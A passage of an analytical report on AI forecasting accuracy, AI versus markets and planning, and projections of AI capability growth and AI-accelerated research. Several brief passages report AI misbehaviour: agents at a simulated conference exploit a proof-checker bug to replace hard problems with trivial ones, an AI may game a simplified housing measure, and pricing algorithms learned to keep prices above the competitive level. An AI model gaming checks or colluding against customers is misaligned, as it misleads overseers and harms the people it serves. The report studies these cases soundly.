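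Together, FutureEval and ForecastBench make a good case that the best AI systems now roughly equal the best human forecasters on short-term questions with clear answers. FutureEval's main weakness is that its questions resolve within months. Its results also leave room for a modest human lead, since the spring confidence interval ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who has an interest in the answer because he works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thought a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people. He now considers it close to them, but does not think recent tournaments prove it their equal. He explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that much of what people call judgment is a shortcut for research they have no time to do. An AI can do a week of that research, such as reading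 Ethiopian election results in Amharic, in half an hour.

If AI forecasts were as accurate as those of the best human forecasters, more people could afford a forecast. Alexander paid $8 for an AI estimate of the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, while a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars. The AI gave 7%, another company's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said between 5% and 10%. Nobody will know for years whether any of them was right.

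### From predicting to deciding

To choose between options, people need a forecast for each one. A council considering parking charges, for example, wants to know how local shops will fare with and without them. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions like these about a year before Alexander (2026) discussed the problem in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and found that the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, though they had no recent measurements.

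Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Councils may introduce parking charges mostly when they are short of money, often because the local economy is doing badly. A forecaster could then correctly predict that shops will struggle if the council charges, even though the charge does them no harm. The council needs to know the effect of the charge itself, but it can never observe the same town both with and without one. The Institute is trying to avoid this problem by using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilizations, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. A game is much simpler than a town, but it may show how much less accurate AI is at predicting the effects of choices than at predicting events.

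AI did much better than managers in one test of choosing between investments. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. All had started after the models' training data ended. For each of the 435 possible pairs, each model predicted which project would raise more. The models received each pair in both orders in case the order affected the answer. The human participants were 346 managers, who compared pairs using the same information, and three investors with business degrees, who ranked the projects under supervision and without technology.

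Csaszar and colleagues then compared the predicted rankings with the money raised, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. People scored between 0.04 and 0.45. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best person. Neither averaging several forecasts nor combining people with AI beat that model alone. By the end of 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was far from the newest model.

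This is strong evidence about a narrow task. Thirty projects is a small sample, and three investors are too few to represent their profession. The outcome also measured how much the public liked a written pitch, which should favor a system trained on an enormous amount of the public's writing. Giving everyone the same information made the comparison fair, but it removed the local knowledge that Hayek valued most in the person on the spot. A manager choosing between projects may know that one engineer is about to leave, which no pitch would mention.

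Running a business is harder, because each decision changes the situation for the next. A simulated business is a cheap test, but Csaszar and colleagues object that simulations score choices by rules their designers already know. Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs, used a real shop, which has no such rules. The model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers while people did the physical work. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but the shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and did not take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks worth about $15.

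Anthropic later had newer models run the shop with better tools for tracking costs and stock. The shop mostly stopped losing money, although staff could still persuade the models to make bad deals. All of these models are old by the standards of December 2026, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what current ones would do. The experiment is more useful for showing which skills forecasting tournaments like FutureEval don't test, such as resisting people who push for a discount.

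Choosing what is worth doing also remains difficult for AI, at least in research. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score at least that high about one time in twenty-five. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. General progress in AI had evidently not made models better at this kind of choice. However, *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would turn out well. The Kickstarter test is better in this respect because it used the money raised to determine who was right.

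Organizations that buy their forecasts may also lose the benefits of making them. Harford cites research by Tetlock and colleagues which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarized. A planning committee that makes its own forecast has to listen to people who disagree. If an AI system supplies the forecast, the committee may get a more accurate answer without having that discussion.

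### The limits of prediction

Nobody yet knows whether AI will forecast much better than the best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly, predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think chance accounts for most of the remaining error and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy. The error due to chance is the *p*(1 − *p*) term in the expected Brier score, where *p* is the event's true probability. If an election is a toss-up, the best possible expected score is 0.25 for a person or a machine.

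The difficulty with this argument is that *p* depends on what the forecaster knows. An election may be a toss-up to someone who has read the polls, but fairly predictable to someone who has also read every local newspaper. AI could therefore reduce error that is unavoidable for people by reading more. Alexander expects the trend to show within a year or two whether AI levels off near the best humans or keeps improving. Current results fit both views, since AI would match people at about this point in either case. AI might also avoid at least one known weakness of superforecasters, who underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts did (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

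The limit on prediction may be much closer for individual lives. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 on the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families when the child was 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The teams had almost 13,000 pieces of information about each of more than 4,000 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine, and many used machine learning. Compared with guessing the average for everyone, the best entries reduced the squared error by only about 20% for grades and hardship and about 5% for the other four outcomes. A simple model using four facts about each family did nearly as well.

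Those teams used the methods of their time, and a survey misses much of what happens in a family, so better data might improve the predictions. But a more capable model given the same survey could not recover facts nobody recorded, such as a car accident three years later. A welfare office that wants to help families before they lose their homes has to choose which ones to help using roughly this kind of information. AI might soon make that choice as well as an experienced caseworker, but both would still miss many families who are later evicted.

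## Comparing AI with organizations, markets and accumulated culture

An AI system that identified families at risk of homelessness as well as an experienced caseworker does would match one person. The caseworker relies on many others, such as the researchers who found which kinds of help keep families housed and the judges who hear appeals. Whether AI can also match what people achieve together depends on how much of human ability comes from other people, and on whether AI systems can build up shared knowledge of their own.

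### How groups come to know more than their members

No living person could recreate the modern world in a lifetime. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) compare a society to a brain whose neurons are people. They argue that a society doesn't need heroic geniuses to innovate, just as a thought doesn't need one particular neuron. They trace innovations to lucky accidents, new combinations of old ideas, and small improvements. At least 22 people made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus and traveling among islands.

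A simple model explains why larger groups can keep more complex skills. Each new generation copies its most skilled member, whose skill is *z*. The average copy is worse than the original by an amount *L*, but some copies turn out better, and *s* measures how much they vary. If the copies follow the distribution used in the model (a Gumbel distribution), the best of *N* learners will on average have a skill of

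*z* − *L* + *s* × ln *N*

The best skill in the group stays level when ln *N* = *L* / *s*. If the average copy loses five points (*L* = 5) and *s* is one point, the group needs about 148 learners to maintain the skill. The skill slowly declines in a smaller group and improves in a larger one.

Several kinds of evidence fit the model. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite research on Pacific islands, where larger and better-connected populations had more tools and more complex ones. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports a computer-based experiment in which groups made more complex virtual objects than any isolated person could in the same time, though individual reasoning still mattered a good deal. The historical evidence is weaker because it consists mostly of chosen examples, and Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that nobody had studied a random sample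 of innovations.

More contact does not always help. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) that a group in which everyone copies everyone else may settle on a poor solution before a better one has time to develop. Electric cars, for example, made up over a third of US car production in 1900, but Ford's Model T beat them on price and range, and they largely disappeared from American roads for a century. Derex and Boyd likewise found that large groups did best when they were only partly connected.

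### Can one machine improve by itself?

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued against Good's intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He objected to treating intelligence as a "brain in jar" that can grow regardless of its situation, and noted that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop ordinary human intelligence. If most human ability comes from the surrounding culture, a machine that redesigns only itself would be unlikely to make explosive progress.

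In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, used the board game Go as its main example. Human players inherit a huge stock of past games and teaching, and even a very talented person who had to reinvent the game alone would lose to a professional. The program AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and became far better than any human after playing against itself for three days. MIRI added that human civilization also taught itself, since there was nobody else to learn from.

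AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without inherited knowledge. But Go has fixed rules, every game ends with a clear winner, and a computer can play as many games as it needs. To rediscover medicine this way, a machine would have to test treatments on patients and wait to see whether they recovered.

Language models, by contrast, began with what people had written. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, therefore compare them with print, markets and bureaucracies rather than with minds. A language model summarizes human writing much as a price summarizes what is happening in an economy, and both lose most of the detail. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. They expect the models to be least accurate in rare or new situations, and deny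 that more data and computing power will turn them into intelligent agents.

This explains where the models' knowledge came from better than it explains what limits that knowledge. Developers now also train models on the models' own attempts at problems, so some of what a model learns was not in the text. Recombining old ideas can also produce new ones. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* attributes most large human innovations to luck and recombination rather than to reasoning about causes. If that is right, recombining what people already know does not distinguish AI from most inventors. Farrell and colleagues themselves expect that large models could find connections no person has noticed.

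### A culture of AI systems

Chollet's argument has less force if there are many machines. Genewein and colleagues point out that a digital system can copy its code and memory without error, read several books within seconds, and run faster on better hardware. Identical systems can also directly share what they learn, by averaging the changes that experience makes to each one's network, whereas people have to use words. They think it plausible that the culture of such systems would eventually develop much faster than human culture.

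They describe three routes by which AI could keep improving itself, each with a parallel in human history:

- Design: AI systems write better learning algorithms or design better chips for their successors. This resembles genetic evolution, except that AI can edit its own code quickly, while human genes change slowly.
- Data: AI systems produce proofs, software and records of solved problems, and later systems learn from them. This is the counterpart of culture. AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, improved in this way while its design stayed fixed.
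- Cooperation: AI systems divide up the work, and the resources they save support further specialists. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity while farming or hunting for food, even with all the right books.

The third route has the least support so far. Genewein and colleagues say that groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel, since the "specialists" are often one general model with different instructions. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites studies in which groups of language-model agents frequently failed to beat a single good agent, though those models are now old. The weak performance of the team of 274 forecasting bots also suggests that similar systems make similar mistakes.

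In the copying model, perfect copying reduces the loss *L* to zero, so even a few AI systems would never forget a skill. It also reduces the variation *s* to zero, which eliminates the errors that occasionally improve on the original. AI systems would therefore need another source of variety, such as different training, different tasks or deliberate experiments.

AI agents might also need institutions. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread through the group. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the agents that cheated. Ideas spread quickly among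 these agents whether or not they were sound, a problem that scientists have spent centuries building journals, reviews and reputations to deal with.

### The abstraction barrier and the mathematics of 2026

AI culture might still be limited to the ideas it inherited. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's coauthors, calls this the abstraction barrier. People formed concepts such as force and cause from their experience of the world, and language models learned from text that already contained those concepts. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot create basic new concepts, because creating them requires someone who experiences the world and connects symbols to it.

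To illustrate the worry, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but only on science from before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. This is an intuition, since nobody has reported such a test. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because no single person in 1600 could have arrived at general relativity either. It took a whole society more than two centuries, with telescopes and laboratories. A fairer test would give many such models instruments and a lot of time.

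Mathematics provides the best evidence from 2026 that AI can go beyond inherited knowledge. One AI proof establishes that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down after a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another settled the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. Genewein and colleagues also list one batch of work that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

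Nobody knew these proofs before, so the models cannot have retrieved them from the literature. Any mathematician could have tried to solve both problems, so the proofs go beyond what the whole field had achieved, not just what one expert had. The AI systems still relied heavily on the field's definitions, methods and earlier results.

The abstraction barrier is harder to test with these results, because people had posed both questions and defined their terms. A proof that answers an old question can still introduce a new concept, so mathematicians could check whether later work takes up ideas from the AI proofs. Even if the barrier exists, Genewein and colleagues think that large numbers of fast AI systems, each no more capable than a person, might far exceed what one person can do. Together, these systems might even reach the threshold for artificial superintelligence, which requires outperforming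 large groups of experts.

### Why social questions are harder to learn from

A proof checker gives a quick answer that does not depend on anyone's interests. By contrast, if builders take three years to respond to a new rule on rents, a town could try only three versions in a decade, even if an AI system designed each one in a second. A hundred towns could try different versions at the same time, but the towns would differ in other ways, and builders might move from one town to another, which would make a bad rule in the second town look good.

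People might also disagree about how to judge the result. If existing tenants pay less but newcomers cannot find a flat, more data will not settle whose interests should count for more. Henrich and Muthukrishna add that ideas of good evidence are part of culture, and that societies differ over whether dreams count as evidence. Even within one country, a court may reject a rumor as evidence when an investor would act on it.

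Simulations give faster answers, but only about the simulated world. Forrester's model of the inner city had this weakness, and a more capable AI would not remove it. An AI trained on a simplified measure may also learn to exploit it, for example by raising a town's housing score without improving anyone's housing. The agents at the simulated conference exploited a fault in a proof checker, and a measure of good government would have many more faults. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of fast and reliable feedback the evaluation problem, and think it could stall AI's self-improvement.

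Some social decisions bring quick feedback. A shop can learn within a day whether a lower price attracted customers. If AI learns best from fast and clear results, it should surpass people at setting prices and ordering stock long before it does at writing constitutions. Markets consist largely of decisions like pricing and ordering, and economists have argued for about a century over whether a central planner could make them instead.

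### Could a computer replace the market?

The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no market prices for them, and so no sensible way to choose between their uses. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything left over. In a 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*, Lange described the market as an old-fashioned computing device. He argued that a modern computer could solve the same equations as the market in less than a second, without putting people through shortages and slumps.

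The equations themselves are not mysterious. In the standard planning model, the economist Wassily Leontief's input-output analysis, total production *x* has to cover what industries use up and what final buyers want:

*x* = *Ax* + *d*

Here *d* is the final demand for each product, and *A* lists how much of each product goes into making a unit of every other. Suppose an economy makes only steel and electricity. Each unit of steel takes 0.4 units of electricity, and each unit of electricity takes 0.25 units of steel. If final buyers want 80 units of steel and 40 of electricity, the economy has to make 100 units of steel and 80 of electricity. The power stations use 20 units of the steel (0.25 × 80), and the steelworks use 40 units of the electricity (0.4 × 100).

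Lange's concession that some economies might be too complex for any computer now matters little. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which favors planning, states that even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an obstacle. It also suggests using machine learning to forecast demand where people's habits change slowly.

Hayek's followers object that nobody can simply give the planner *A* and *d*. A baker who invents a new loaf does not know how many people will buy it, and neither do the customers until they see it on the shelf with its price, next to other loaves. Its entry in *d* does not exist until people choose. Likewise, *A* changes whenever a steelworks finds a way to use less electricity, and the steelworks may look for one only because electricity has become expensive. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* similarly argues that market outcomes emerge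 from choices and actions. In a column that Addis Fortune (2026) reprinted, the economist Daron Acemoglu reads Hayek as concerned with creating information as much as with using it. On that reading, even an all-powerful language model could not replace the market.

### What stronger AI changes

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. First, sensors, sales records and language models can capture knowledge that once only the person on the spot had, so it can be sent to a head office. Second, AI lets the head office process much more of this knowledge, such as the daily records of a thousand shops, which a manager could not read.

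Their model shows how much the second change could matter. A company has *N* branches, and its head office can process information from only *K* of them. Running the branches together multiplies the value of a local manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of that value the manager could get by working alone. If all the branches are alike and local knowledge can travel, central ownership is certain to be more efficient when

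λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

Suppose a business has ten branches and α is 0.2. If the head office can handle only two branches, λ must exceed about 6.2 to guarantee that centralizing is better, a level few businesses could hope to reach. If AI lets the head office handle all ten, a λ of about 1.25 is enough. Centralizing may still be better at lower values, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If local knowledge cannot be transferred, the model supports Hayek, and the local managers should own the branches.

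Some companies used computers to centralize decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. But both companies still bought and sold in markets, and their customers could go elsewhere. These cases are good evidence that computers can make a firm more centralized, but they give little reason to think a computer could run an economy without prices to learn from.

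Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons for keeping decisions local. AI may do badly in rare situations with little data, signals take time to travel, and the law may require a human decision or the public may insist on one. They expect the problem with rare situations to matter less as AI improves. Legal requirements and public preferences could last much longer, because better predictions do not remove them.

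The available direct comparison of planning and markets is only a simulation. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) built artificial economies with 150 industries and 140 firms, then scored a planner and a market on unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other harms. Lower scores are better. In the first ten economies, the planner averaged 0.102 and the market 0.307. An improved market with more trading between places scored 0.268.

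Fernández Salguero warns against taking this as proof that planning works better. Only the planner could use the table of what each industry needs. In a typical run, about 41% of industries had no firm, so the market could not supply their products however well it worked. The simulation also assumed that the planner never violated people's rights. Above all, nobody in it could invent a product, so it left out the discovery that Hayek's followers consider the market's main achievement. The study is more useful as a list of what a fair test would need, including the same technology for both sides and a chance for each to discover something new.

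### Markets run by AI agents

AI may also transform markets as people let agents buy, sell and bargain for them. Such agents could search every shop and compare every offer, which would bring real markets closer to the ideal in economics textbooks. Hadfield and Koh warn that biases shared by the agents could distort prices. They say two conditions would prevent the distortion: each buyer is too small to move the price, and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Millions of agents running on the same few models could easily fail the second condition. If they all overrate one brand of washing machine, its price will rise even though people don't like it any more than before.

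More searching does not always lead to better choices either. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang (2025) in which AI "clones" look for good matches for the people they represent. Each clone can consider an unlimited number of candidates but represents its person slightly inaccurately. When enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves. This is a smaller version of Hayek's problem, since the missing knowledge is what one person wants, and that person may learn it only by meeting someone.

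Agents may also learn to work against their customers. In experiments, separate pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and Hadfield and Koh cite real-world evidence from German petrol stations after pricing software arrived in 2017. Individually more capable traders can thus make a market worse for everyone else. But agents that can read one another's code could make binding commitments that people cannot, and cooperate where people would expect to be cheated.

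Genewein and colleagues think large groups of AI systems might organize themselves through prices and auctions, or under a central system that can communicate with every member at once. Which arrangement works better probably depends on the task, as it does for people, but there is little evidence so far. When Hadfield and Koh wrote in 2025, few tests measured how AI agents behave in groups, and the scores they reported came from models that are now long out of date. Forecasts that economies of AI agents will soon outperform human markets therefore rest mainly on theory.

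## Projecting how fast AI capability will grow

Forecasters usually estimate when AI will be able to do the work of an institution by starting with a measured trend and extending it, such as growth in the computing power used for AI or in the length of tasks AI can complete. More ambitious projections add feedback, because AI that helps with AI research may speed up the trend. The dates below are for capability only and exclude delays that companies or governments choose.

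### Effective compute

AI developers get more computing power each year because chips improve and because they buy more chips. Better algorithms add to this by reaching the same result with fewer calculations. Effective compute multiplies all of these gains together. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, that spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and that better algorithms make each calculation worth three times as much. Yearly growth is then

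1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold, which would mean a thousandfold increase in three years and a ten-billionfold increase in ten.

The hardware figure is based on six decades of data, but the other two are based on only about one decade. For recent models, one estimate of the gain from algorithms is six times a year instead of three. That would double the yearly growth factor, giving 32 times as much effective compute after five years.

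Growth in spending is the factor most likely to stop. Suppose the industry spends $100 billion on hardware this year. If spending grew 2.5-fold annually, in five years it would reach about $9.8 trillion a year, more than the output of any country except the United States and China. If spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year. Genewein and colleagues cautiously assume that the cost of running AI falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. Even if the best AI stopped improving, a town council could eventually afford work that only the largest companies can pay for now.

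The weak point of this method is inferring ability from effective compute. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to some measure of ability, then tenfold growth each year produces steady progress, whereas if ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues think nobody yet knows which is right. "Scaling laws" predict quite well how a model's performance improves with computing power, but only over a limited range, and some break down. The method is therefore better for projecting how much AI there will be than how well it will judge a merger or a housing law.

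### METR's time horizons

Time horizons are a more direct measure of what AI can do. METR fits a curve to how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, and the answers can be checked.

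The trend used to be slower. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months in its original data, which ran from 2019 to 2025. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days, or four and a half months, for the first part of 2025. Newsroom America reported four months for the original chart, which is closer to this later pace. Some of the acceleration may have come from developers moving a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. That source of acceleration cannot last, because the share cannot exceed 100%.

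The measurements are also rough. When METR updated its tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the present pace, an error that large would shift projected dates by only about four months, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. A bias in who did which tasks would matter more. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, they would finish sooner, so the longest tasks would look shorter than they are and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

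A tenfold increase in task length also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose by roughly the same amount each time task length doubled. This supports extending the trend in a straight line only up to the longest tasks in the data, and a useful extrapolation has to go much further.

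### An extrapolation worked through

The number of doublings needed to reach a target is log<sub>2</sub>(target ÷ 27 hours). Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the time from November 2026 to the target.

| Target | Human hours | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of one person's work | 80 | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| One person's work year | 2,000 | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
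| 10,000 people for ten years | 200 million | 22.8 | about 7 years | about 13 years |

AI would reach the work-year mark in September 2028 at the present pace or in mid-2030 at the older one. It would reach the last row, the low end of Genewein and colleagues' threshold for artificial superintelligence, in about 2033 or 2040, respectively.

The two-week target is the most useful because people can check it soon. Sarma and colleagues advise that once AI can complete several-week software projects without help, governments should revise any plan that assumes slow progress. AI could reach that point during 2027 if METR's trend holds.

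The later dates treat a project's total working hours as the length of one task, so they are not forecasts. One person would need 100,000 years to work 200 million hours. In a real project of that size, most of the 10,000 people work in parallel on jobs lasting days or weeks, while others define the jobs and combine the results. AI could do most of the jobs long before its time horizon reached 200 million hours. But it could do every job well and still be unable to divide up the project, an ability that tests on single tasks do not measure.

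The time horizon is also the task length at which AI fails half the time. If a model is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about 9 hours and a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. Programmers can partly get around this by running a task several times and keeping an attempt that passes the tests. With a 50% success rate, five independent attempts would have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. Legislatures can't use this method for something like a housing law, because they can't pass several versions and keep the one that works.

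Progress on software may not carry over to such decisions at all. The research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures of AI ability and found it mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. It did not find the same acceleration on a machine-learning test that gave models no outside tools, though it had little earlier data for comparison.

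Even in software companies, AI completes much shorter tasks in daily work than METR's chart implies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on another index, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. If both horizons grew equally fast, a 33-fold gap would put OpenAI's internal horizon five doublings, or about 18 months, behind METR's. But between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections, so the lag could lengthen.

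Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six models on office tasks its own employees do, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The dates in the table are therefore more likely to be too early than too late for ordinary work in organizations, unless AI speeds up its own development.

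### How AI research could feed on itself

The extrapolation assumes that the doubling time stays fixed. With recursive self-improvement it could change, and a simple equation shows how:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*<sup>*r*</sup>

Here *A* is the capability of AI, the left-hand side is how fast it grows, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *r* is the return on research effort once AI does the research. Better AI contributes more research, which raises *r*. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work, which lowers *r*. Each doubling takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next three depend on *r* as follows:

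| Return *r* | Length of each doubling, in months | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Slows down |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Stays steady (exponential) |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Speeds up |

When *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that an infinite number of them would fit into 41 months. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth. They point out that in a finite world something always slows it down long before it becomes infinite, so the curve ends up S-shaped. Nobody knows when that would happen in AI research. The return could be well above 1 for two years and then fall below it when chips run short.

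Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is a reason to include *A* on the right-hand side of the equation, but not a reason to think *r* is greater than 1. Faster progress would not prove that *r* is greater than 1 either, because companies are also hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Forecasters need to know how much of the recent progress is due to AI before they can learn anything about *r*.

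### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

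On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but this figure depends a good deal on the choice of data. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent gain, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers.

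A small pilot experiment supports the idea that newer models save researchers time. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. The experiment covered one engineering task with a clear measure of success, whereas choosing what to research has no such measure. After evaluating the later Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step forward on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

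### The AI Futures Project's model

Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment to update the AI Futures Project's model, which simulates how AI takes over AI research and how much this speeds up later progress. The main milestone they forecast is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers. An important input is "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. They run the model many times with different input values, and the spread of results shows how uncertain the forecast is.

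They calculated that, if METR is right, AI now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. (Counting 80% of a doubling as AI's share gives 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74.) The model had not led them to expect this. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the team's settings gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and in these the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. They got a later date when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. They compared the result with several simpler projections:

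| What the projection extends | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| The research speed-up that comes with each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |

After considering all of these, every team member thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

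The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of their data. Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment influenced their forecast most. They also used inputs from Anthropic, and they acknowledge that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4, as the data from all developers suggest, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.3 times instead of 1.7, and the case for moving the date would be much weaker.

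When something a model gave less than a 4% chance seems to have happened, either an unlikely event occurred or the model was wrong. Keeping only the matching futures accounts for the unlikely event but doesn't correct the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model without reaching firm conclusions, and they published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. Their work is good evidence that an automated researcher in 2027 is possible, but weaker evidence that one is likely.

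### Testing AI on original research

If AI were close to automating research, it should be able to complete an original project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested this by asking two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a technique that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

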